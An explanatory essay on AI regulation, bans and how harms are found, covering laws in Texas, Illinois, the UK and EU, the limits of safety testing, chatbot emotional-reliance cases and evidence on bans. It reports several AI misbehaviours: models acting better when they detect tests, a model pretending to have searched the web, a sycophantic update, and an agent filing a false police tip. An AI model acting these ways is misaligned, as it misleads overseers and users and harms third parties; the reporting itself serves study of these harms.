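The EU ban applies mainly to products, and whether a product is banned depends partly on its safeguards. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), in force since 1 January 2026, depends on intent instead. It forbids developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging suicide or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It also prohibits developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes.

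TRAIGA would probably cover the app that advertises undressing people. It would not cover the general image generator, however badly its filters worked, because the company intends it for other uses. The word "sole" might even protect an app that undresses people and also designs birthday cards, although a judge might treat the card feature as a pretext.

The same approach greatly affects hiring software. If a program rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, that result alone does not violate TRAIGA, because Texas would have to show that somebody meant to discriminate. The attorney general must also give an offender 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

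A ban based on intent gives honest developers considerable certainty, because they know what they intended and are not responsible for customers who misuse their systems. But it also gives them less reason to look for problems. A developer who never tests a hiring program for bias can truthfully say that any discrimination was unintended, even though it harms the rejected applicants just as much.

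British law makes it a crime to make or supply tools that generate "purported" intimate images, which are fakes that look like photographs or films of a real person. The offences are in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on them. Because supplying a tool is itself an offence, police need not wait until somebody has used it on a victim. A separate offence covers people who create such images of adults without consent, so the law in England and Wales also applies to private users, whom the EU ban seems to miss.

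Any ban on a tool has to distinguish it from similar tools with ordinary uses. A patient person can make a fake nude with standard photo-editing software, so a ban on everything capable of producing one would be far too broad. A ban on tools designed to make fake nudes works well against dedicated apps but less well against general models. The Fraud Act 2006 handles a similar problem by making it a crime to supply an article knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. Under that approach, supplying an ordinary printer is legal and supplying a bank-card cloner usually is not, but prosecutors have to prove what the supplier knew or intended.

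### Where therapy ends and wellness begins

Illinois's 2025 therapy law restricts therapy as a service, whether or not it uses AI. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The penalty for a violation is up to $10,000.

The law defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" is so broad that by itself it could cover a meditation app. The main limit is the exemption for self-help materials and educational resources that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy. The law also exempts religious counselling and peer support, in which people who have lived with mental illness help others.

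The law's title includes the word "wellness", but the law does not define it. A company that wants to sell a wellness product in Illinois therefore has to stay within the self-help exemption, which depends partly on how the company describes the product. The table applies the law to some invented examples.

| Product | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An app with recorded breathing exercises | Yes | It is self-help material and does not claim to be therapy |
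| A chatbot sold as an AI therapist for depression | No | It offers therapy that no licensed professional conducts |
| The same chatbot, sold as a wellness coach | Doubtful | It no longer claims to offer therapy, but it still tries to treat depression |
| A chatbot that a psychologist gives patients for comfort between sessions | No | A professional may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients |
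| A program that reminds the psychologist's patients of appointments | Yes | Scheduling is administrative support |

The doubtful case is commercially important. The Associated Press reported in September 2025, weeks after the law took effect, that the mental-health app Earkick had changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". A competing app, Ash, told Illinois users that it was unavailable in the state. A company can relabel its chatbot quickly, and a depressed user may still get the same replies.

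Illinois's regulator could judge a chatbot by what it does rather than by its label, and might treat it as therapy if it assesses symptoms, sets treatment goals and checks on progress. Companies then couldn't escape the law by rewording their websites. But a general-purpose chatbot will do all three for a user who asks, so the regulator would have to decide whether its developer was offering therapy too.

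The law is stricter for licensed professionals in one respect. They may not leave therapeutic communication to AI, and in a clinical or professional setting this includes emotional support, reassurance or empathy in response to distress. A psychologist therefore cannot give a patient a carefully tested chatbot to use on bad nights. The patient can still download a general-purpose chatbot that the psychologist has never seen, which may be less safe.

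Even the appointment program can produce an edge case. Suppose it reminds a patient about her Tuesday appointment, and she replies that she cannot get out of bed. If the program answers that it is sorry and that this sounds very hard, it has arguably offered empathy in response to distress. The psychologist could avoid the problem by having the program forward such messages to a person, which would probably also be better for the patient.

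### Writing Article 5 as logic

If a ban were precise enough, a computer might be able to apply it. In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025) and the computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller translated parts of the AI Act into deontic logic, which adds symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. They entered the formulas in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical reasoning.

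They translated Article 5, as it stood before the nudification ban, into formulas. One automated tool then checked whether example judgements followed from the formulas. Another searched for countermodels, which are imaginable situations where the formulas hold but the judgement is false, and confirmed that sets of formulas did not contradict each other. The tools gave correct answers.

The conditions for providers in the nudification ban could take a similar form:

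M ∧ (P ∨ (F ∧ R ∧ ¬S))

Here M means the system makes the prohibited material, and P means this is its intended purpose. F means the outcome is reasonably foreseeable, R means users can reproduce it without significant technical modification, and S means the safeguards are reasonable and adequate. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, confirms in *Prohibited practices* that the conditions are cumulative, so "and" is the right way to join them. A computer can calculate from the formula that a system with F, R and M but neither P nor S is illegal to sell, but not whether filters that stop 99% of attempts make S true.

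Duties that arise when somebody breaks another duty are harder to translate. Lawniczak sets out an example from the rules for high-risk systems, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The system ought to comply with the requirements.
2. If it does not comply, the provider ought to correct it.
3. If it complies, the provider ought not to correct it.
4. It does not comply.

The simplest deontic logic can produce a contradiction from these statements. Since the system does not comply, the provider ought to correct it. But this logic derives duties from ideal worlds, where the system complies and the provider leaves it alone, so it can also imply that the provider ought not to correct it. A more elaborate version avoids the contradiction by distinguishing ideal duties from the duties people have once something has gone wrong. The automated tools handled selected examples correctly in that version.

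Someone still has to decide what the law means before translating it into formulas. After a colleague's comment, Lawniczak acknowledged that statement 3 might be better read as saying that the provider "need not" correct a compliant system, rather than "ought not" to. The two readings lead to different formulas, and the software cannot determine which one the legislators meant.

The experiments also left out several features that the researchers had found in the Act, including exceptions, deadlines and duties that depend on what a company believes. They left out vague terms too, such as "strictly necessary", the condition for police use of live facial recognition. Fuzzy logic, which gives statements a degree of truth between 0 and 1, could represent these terms. But someone would have to choose each number, such as 0.7 for the adequacy of a company's filters, and the regulator would still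 have to decide whether to fine the company.

Formal logic may be more useful to drafters than to judges. A program that checked for conflicts between the main nudification ban and the exclusion for harmless edits might have found the face-swapping problem while legislators could still add a sentence, but only if somebody had thought to represent the face and the body separately.

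## How harmful uses are discovered, and how rules catch up

Legislators can only forbid a harmful use that somebody has noticed or imagined. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that governments could easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he argued, people and businesses rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

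Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma of control, such as keeping several options open and choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that people who cite the dilemma often overlook these remedies. A school could follow his advice by buying marking software on a one-year contract and having its teachers mark some of the essays themselves. If the software turned out to be unfair, the school could drop it within months, which would be much harder if it had already let its examiners go.

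Governments have also done better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that they have managed many risks fairly well since Collingridge wrote. A new engine emits familiar pollutants, so regulators can predict much of the damage without fully understanding the engine. Nobody can calculate the chance of a nuclear accident precisely, but a small number of skilled operators run the reactors, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Governments have struggled most when a harm arose in an unfamiliar way, when it depended on how people reacted to the technology, or when the technology was as loosely defined as AI. All three conditions apply to a chatbot that lonely people come to depend on.

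Chatbots are easier to control than cars in one respect, because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model for every customer within a day or so, without a recall. Much of the delay in dealing with harm from chatbots therefore comes from finding it and deciding what to do about it.

### Why testing misses rare failures

Suppose a company runs 10,000 test conversations with a new chatbot and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the chatbot fails in no more than about 3 conversations in 10,000. If the chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, that rate would allow up to about 30,000 failures a day.

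After n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The rule comes from medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors not to conclude that a treatment carries no risk just because no patient has yet been harmed.

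In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how often a faulty model would pass. The table gives the chance of a perfect result for three test sizes and the number of failures the same rate would cause in 100 million conversations.

| True failure rate | Failures a day | 520 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% |
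| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.4% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | about 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. It would almost certainly expose a model that failed once in 100 attempts, so Kaur argues that such tests have some value. But a model that failed once in 10,000 attempts would get a perfect score about 95% of the time.

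The table understates how many failures are possible because test prompts are rarely independent. Developers often write a few hundred templates and vary the wording. If the 10,000 prompts were 400 templates with 25 variations each, and the results within each template were slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical), they would provide about as much information as 2,900 independent prompts. The upper limit would rise to roughly 100,000 failures a day.

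Test prompts may also be unlike anything customers type. Kaur compared 9,089 real requests to chatbots with the prompts in AdvBench and a similar test set, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. If the tests leave out a whole kind of conversation, such as a teenager confiding in a chatbot every night for months, a chatbot with a perfect score could still fail often in those conversations.

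*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to predict rare failures from a small test. A model that nearly always refuses a dangerous question may still answer it once in a thousand attempts. The researchers measured how likely each question was to get a harmful answer, then used the riskiest questions to predict what would happen with many more. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Such forecasts can help a company decide whether to worry, but not whether to expect 3,000 failures or 30,000. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones, so it cannot predict harm from a use that nobody thought to test.

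### Looking for harm before release

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to anticipate harmful uses. A company lists who might use its product and who else it might affect, then considers what could go wrong and how to prevent it. Adam's Law in California will require one for companion chatbots that children use. The older practice of environmental impact assessment gives some reason to doubt how well this will work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concludes that environmental assessments rarely guided decisions as their supporters had hoped and often became a matter of procedure.

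*RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that researchers have built to help developers think of more ways a technology could cause harm. AHA! uses a language model to suggest how a failure might hurt different groups of people. ExploreGen proposes possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the EU AI Act's risk categories. BLIP collects unwanted consequences of earlier technologies from online articles.

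*Farsight* (2024) reports an experiment with one such tool, which shows developers news of past AI incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms. The researchers asked 42 people who build AI prototypes to imagine the harms of an email summariser. The participants then practised on another product with either a version of Farsight or a written guide based on existing resources, and finally imagined the harms of an article summariser without help. Those who used the full version of Farsight thought of 2.4 more harms on average than they had before, while those who used the guide did no better.

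Seven researchers rated the additional harms as no more likely or severe, but they barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer with this tool gets a longer list of harms but little help deciding which ones matter. One participant said that "you don't find out the edge cases until you actually work with it".

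Companies could also ask the public, who know more about how they use chatbots at home. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 American adults scenarios based largely on real incidents. Participants described many different risks and were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of problems with developers' earlier decisions, such as how a company collected its data. The public may therefore be good at suggesting situations to test but poor at identifying what in the design caused a problem.

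Red-teaming means having people or programs try to make a system misbehave, as the consumer groups did when they got talking toys to discuss knives. A skilled attacker can find in an afternoon what thousands of fixed prompts would miss. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones. If that attack fails once, the failure is as good a sign of safety as a perfect score on about 4,400 ordinary prompts for a harm that occurs once in a thousand attempts. But an attack that works on nearly every model, safe or unsafe, reveals very little. Red-teaming is also better at finding harms that happen quickly, because a short test doesn't give a hired tester time to become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

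OpenAI has tried to make tests more like real use by replaying old conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations that the company had stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies, and after release the researchers compared their predictions with the model's actual behavior. The study used about 1.3 million conversations.

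Replayed conversations look less like tests than traditional evaluations do. This matters because models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. A detector classified almost all the conversations in OpenAI's traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations, and the rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Replaying also predicted changes in behaviour better. When a type of misbehaviour became at least one and a half times more or less common, replaying predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time in the categories where the researchers could compare methods, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts. In hindsight, the method would also have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for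 something.

It was worse at predicting how often things would go wrong. The researchers expected GPT-5.4 to show the calculator fault in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated and real systems. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model.

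Replaying conversations cannot find every problem either. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it, but at 100 million conversations a day it would happen about ten times. The new model also writes only one reply to each conversation, so the test cannot show how months of its replies would affect someone.

### Looking for harm after release

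Once a product is on sale, the public mostly learns about harm from the news. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collect these reports. An entry usually describes what happened to a particular person, so the databases are good at showing that a kind of harm exists. They don't reliably show how common it is, because a rising count may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists have become more interested.

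*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the databases can miss. The AI Incident Database had 2 entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans brought the subject up. From OpenAI's published figures and estimates of how many people use chatbots, the researchers calculated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

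Over the same period, they estimated, the number of conversations in which people sought this kind of help rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third even though the number that did grew. A regulator who looked only at that number would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous, but looking only at the share might hide the increase in people getting bad answers.

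The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. OpenAI measured its models' failure rates on conversations it described as challenging, and Mengesha and colleagues applied those rates to all conversations about suicide. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Even if the 2025 figure were a hundred times too high, there would still have been 40,000 bad conversations that year, compared with a dozen database entries.

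Companies can count such conversations directly because they hold the records. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, uses a model to summarise conversations without personal details and group similar ones, so staff can study patterns without reading anybody's chats. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that people sought emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations on its Claude app. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that are too small, so it can miss a new kind of harm while it appears in only a few conversations. Outsiders cannot check the figures or make a company publish them.

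Mandatory incident reports could fill some of these gaps, as they do in aviation. Mengesha and colleagues found that AI companies' existing reporting duties are narrow. The EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems, and of the general-purpose models it considers riskiest, report serious incidents, but nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law on the most advanced models, and the similar New York law that takes effect in 2027, cover only a few developers. Both laws concern catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so a teenager's suicide after months of chatting would normally fall outside them.

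Lawsuits reveal more detail than any other source, because a court can order a company to hand over chat records and internal emails. But they arrive late and mostly concern deaths. Few people would sue over a lesser harm, such as a year of lost sleep. A family also needs to find the conversations before suing, and if the parties settle, much of the evidence may never become public.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

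In the 1960s, Weizenbaum's colleagues told his chatbot ELIZA their secrets, and people have known since then that users can become attached to a chatbot. In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks talking to a chatbot called Eliza. Both were warnings, but nobody could tell from them how many people were at risk.

OpenAI also had a warning by August 2024, when ChatGPT already had far more users than any companion app. In its safety report on GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, the company said that some people had spoken to the model during early testing as if they had formed a bond with it. One had told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI called for further study of emotional reliance.

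In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, that February. A Florida judge later allowed the case to proceed. From then on, every company offering a chatbot to teenagers could read a detailed account of what might go wrong.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies in March 2025. One used automated classifiers to look for emotional language in millions of ChatGPT conversations, and found it concentrated among a small group of users. In the other, nearly a thousand people used ChatGPT for four weeks, and those who chose to use it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers could not tell how much of this the chatbot had caused.

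Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the company's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the parents' figure is right, the company's computers held this evidence while he was alive, but nobody acted on it.

Two weeks after his death, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users quickly posted examples, and within days OpenAI began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI later said that the update had done well in its standard tests and that people who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

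This failure was common enough that a few hundred conversations would have revealed it if anybody had scored them for flattery. More tests that didn't measure flattery would not have helped. OpenAI also said it had not fully appreciated how many people now came to ChatGPT for personal advice, so it had missed a change in use as well as a fault in the model.

The rollback took about a day, which suggests that Collingridge's worry about control barely applied. It applied more strongly in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. The engineers could withdraw the old model in an afternoon, but users' attachment to it made it hard to keep the model withdrawn. Some protested, and OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to it again.

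OpenAI published its first figures on users in crisis in October 2025. In a given week, as Mengesha and colleagues note, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of some 800 million weekly users. The company estimated that a further 0.15%, possibly including some of the same people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The figures show that OpenAI could measure the problem, and it could presumably have done so earlier. They don't establish that ChatGPT caused anyone's crisis. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product this popular will have many users in crisis.

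The table compares an early warning that each party could have acted on with a later response.

| Party | Early warning | Later response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024: its own safety report | September 2025: parental controls | 13 months |
| Character Technologies | October 2024: Garcia's lawsuit | November 2025: ends open-ended chats for under-18s | 13 months |
| California's legislators | October 2024: Garcia's lawsuit | October 2025: first law on companion chatbots | 12 months |
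| Eight state attorneys general | August 2025: the Raines' lawsuit | October 2026: lawsuits against OpenAI | 14 months |
| European Commission | March 2023: Belgian news reports | May 2026: marks therapy chatbots for monitoring | 38 months |

The table makes the companies look slightly worse than they were, since they already had some safeguards, such as messages about crisis lines. The early warnings available in August 2024 justified modest measures, such as letting parents link their accounts to their children's or testing how the model behaved in very long conversations, but they were too weak as evidence to justify taking ChatGPT away from anyone. OpenAI admitted a year later that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

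### The suits by eight states

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that dozens of private suits came earlier, as did suits by Florida in June and British Columbia in September.

The eight states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more (People's Daily Online, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona also claims that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to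 adults*, 2026).

The states are relying on consumer protection laws that predate chatbots. Under these laws, a state can usually win by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that its product caused a particular death. This partly avoids the difficulty of proving causation, which defeats many private claims over slow harms. The states may also obtain internal records showing what OpenAI knew and when.

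OpenAI told Levy that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. It also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it. But a small group could still be seriously dependent on it. If 99% of teenagers used ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and the other 1% used it for eight hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes. It would be more useful to know how many teenagers spend more than, say, three hours a day on it, and whether that number is growing.

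### How rules are updated

Every year, the European Commission must assess whether to change the EU AI Act's lists of prohibited practices (Article 5) and high-risk uses (Annex III). The next step depends on which list is involved.

The Commission can add a high-risk use itself through a delegated act, a kind of regulation it adopts under powers the legislators gave it. The change becomes law unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if either asks for longer. Banning a use takes new legislation, which both the Parliament and the governments have to pass.

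The EU is slow to ban uses of AI because a ban needs more agreement than a set of safeguards, though it makes sense that it should. The ban on nudification apps began to apply about eleven months after the scandal over Grok's images, and it came that quickly only because legislators were already amending the AI Act for other reasons. Otherwise, the Commission would have had to draft a bill and wait for negotiations to begin.

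The quicker route may also be unavailable for therapy chatbots, because a chatbot that comforts people at home does not clearly belong to any of Annex III's eight areas. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the Commission does not have to report on whether to add new areas until August 2028. It could propose a change sooner but is not required to.

Yearly review works only if reviewers have cases to examine, and governments had few concrete ones in the first review. Better incident reporting would help. If companies had to tell the Commission each year how many users showed signs of dependence, it would not have to wait for a lawsuit in Florida or a story in a Belgian newspaper to learn of harm.

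American states have no such timetable, but some have moved faster. California enacted Adam's Law 13 months after the Raines sued, though most of it will apply only from July 2027, more than two years after Adam's death. New York's companion law takes effect sooner. Legislators may need to amend it more often, however, because it lists forbidden features and a company could invent a harmful one that is not on the list.

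A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. The toy bans in California and New York both have one. Such a clause forces legislators to revisit the law, but it does not ensure that they examine it carefully. The US Congress put end dates on several surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, then extended them repeatedly before letting them lapse in 2020. Legislators who have learned nothing new will tend to renew a popular ban and let an unpopular one expire. A clause requiring a study, like the one New York dropped from its toy ban, makes a careful decision more likely.

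A standard such as "reasonable safeguards" needs less updating than a precise rule, and regulators can issue new guidelines in months. Both approaches work well when filters improve or people find new ways around them, but they don't help when the harm falls outside the rule's subject.

### Harm that nobody asked for

AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, create a different problem for lists of forbidden uses. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one case, Fortune reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. It took about two months for anyone to detect the incident and report it to the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

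A list of forbidden uses could include sending false information to the police, but it would not have prevented this case, because such a list restricts what people may do with a system and nobody had set out to use Claude for that. Checking the user's intent would have found nothing wrong.

Rules about what an agent may do by itself would work better. A company could require a person's approval before an agent submits a form to a public body, or keep agents off the live internet during tests, as Anthropic did for its internal evaluations after these incidents. Such rules apply whatever anybody's purpose is, so they also cover harmful actions nobody has thought of yet, as long as the agent needs the same permission to carry them out. However, an agent that stops for approval every few minutes saves its user much less time.

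These incidents are also harder to discover. A user can read a chatbot's bad advice, but the person who set an agent to work may never see everything it did. The police had no obvious way to tell that an AI had written the tip. The best record was in Anthropic's logs, so the public depended on the company to look through them and report what it found.

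## Whether bans reduce harm, and what they cost

When a school bans chatbots for homework, the ban does not help pupils who ignore it. It may not help those who obey it either, if they copy a friend's answers instead, and it hurts anyone who was using the chatbot to understand the lesson. Judging a ban therefore requires knowing how many people stop using the tool, whether less use means less harm, and what benefits people lose by stopping.

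A simple formula combines the three questions. If N people stop because of a ban, its net benefit is

N × [(h − h′) − (b − b′)]

Here h and b are the average harm and benefit of the banned use per person, and h′ and b′ are the harm and benefit of whatever people do instead. Weak enforcement makes N smaller, so a good ban achieves less. But if the bracketed term is negative, the ban does net harm, and stricter enforcement increases it. The formula leaves out people who continue in secret, who may take more risks than before.

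### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Two economists at Monash University used the sudden block to measure what programmers lost.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italians' output after Italy banned ChatGPT with the change in Austria and France over the same days (difference-in-differences). Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a software version on a given day fell by about half, from roughly 2.4%, then recovered after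 two business days. Their other measures of output showed no clear change, nor did the output of users who listed no organisation.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) then replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It reports no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the block, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced programmers closed somewhat fewer bug reports and other open tasks. Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because its mistakes had been wasting more of their time than its help saved.

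When the economists changed the sample and the measures, an apparent loss became a gain for some users, so neither figure is very reliable. Both also cover only a few days and the early 2023 version of ChatGPT. Programmers rely far more on AI now, and a sudden block would probably harm their work much more.

The evidence on evasion is clearer. On the first working day of the block, searches in Italy for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point index. Use of hard-to-detect connections to the anonymity network Tor rose by about 9% over the week. These figures cover all internet users in Italy, and a search for a VPN doesn't prove that anyone used one to reach ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian block, points out that evasion also affects estimates of the losses a ban causes. If 40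 of every 100 users got round the block and the other 60 each lost ten hours of work, the average loss across all 100 would be six hours.

Italians could also switch to another product, since GitHub's AI coding assistant still worked. The same has happened on a larger scale in China, where ChatGPT is banned. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) reports that about 80% of secondary pupils in one Chinese county were using generative AI by June 2025, mostly Chinese chatbots. Blocking one product may solve a problem specific to that product, such as unlawful data collection, but it is a poor way to stop pupils from having AI do their homework.

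### Who obeys a ban

New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, citing concerns about learning, safety and accuracy. Pupils could still use it on their phones or at home, where they did their homework. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy and wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked the technology's potential. Four months was too short to see much effect on exam results, so the reversal is little evidence of whether the block worked. The city's 2026 moratorium for younger pupils covers more software but also leaves use at home unrestricted.

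In *Will Artificial Intelligence Get in the Way of Achieving Gender Equality?*, Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson (2024) asked 595 students at a Norwegian business school to imagine a course that either allowed or banned generative AI, with the version randomly assigned. The ban reduced the share who intended to use AI from 87.3% to 66.7% among men and from 82.8% to 45.6% among women. Women with the best school grades were especially likely to say they would obey. A ban like this mainly affects conscientious students, who lose the most if AI helps students learn and benefit the most if it harms learning.

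American students surveyed at Middlebury College in Vermont seemed much more willing to obey restrictions. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) reports that 52.5% said they would be likely to use AI if there were no restrictions, and 13.3% if it were banned. Each student rated all the policies, which may have exaggerated the difference in their answers. The Norwegian school's students were also among the heaviest users of AI in the country. In both surveys, students described what they would do, which may differ from what they do.

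Supervision makes more difference than either survey suggests. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes a later experiment at Middlebury in which two supervisors watched each room, and almost nobody in the group barred from using AI used it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) examines ALEKS, an online maths platform that also runs college placement tests. After ChatGPT's release, students taking those tests unsupervised spent much less time on word problems, which they could paste into a chatbot. In supervised tests, the time returned to its old level, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*.

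The accountancy firm EisnerAmper surveyed 1,017 American desk workers who had used AI in the past year (Accounting Today's *People say they'd use AI even if it was banned*). If their employer banned AI, 28.3% would keep using it and another 14.5% might. Only 22% said their employer monitored AI use. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, 66% of office workers admitted using AI tools they thought their employer did not permit (TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*). Both are company surveys, and the first left out people who don't use AI, so neither gives a reliable rate for all workers. But they suggest a serious risk, because someone hiding AI use may paste a client's records into a personal account that the employer cannot check.

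*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), a survey of 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, found that employers' restrictions often kept workers from using ChatGPT even when they expected it to save time. These workers may not have lost much pay as a result. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys to official employment records and ruled out effects of chatbots on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. But that result mostly concerns the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, and an employer could lose useful work without anybody's wages changing.

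### Banning AI answers on Stack Exchange

Stack Exchange is a network of websites where volunteers answer questions on subjects from programming to parenting. By April 2023, 18 of its communities had banned AI-generated answers. Moderators looked for these answers by eye and with detection software, deleted them, and suspended some of the people who posted them.

*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared communities that banned generative AI with similar ones that did not. In those with a ban, the number of questions rose by 13% on average, while the share that got an accepted answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. The number of answers per question did not change. The first two figures imply that roughly 9% more questions got an accepted answer on time (1.13 × 0.967 ≈ 1.09), though each person asking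 had a slightly lower chance of getting one.

The effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology and mathematics. Questions increased where AI was less reliable and where people valued contact with one another, while timely answers became rarer where AI had answered questions well. This is unusually direct evidence about how people substitute between AI and human answers, because some seem to have returned to asking other people once they could expect a human reply. But the ban covered only what people posted, so anyone who preferred a chatbot could still use one privately.

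### What pupils learn with a chatbot

In autumn 2023, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils were in about fifty classes and had four 90-minute maths sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). One group practised with textbooks and notes, and another could also use a chatbot much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor version of the chatbot, which used teachers' input to give hints instead of answers (Knowledge at Wharton).

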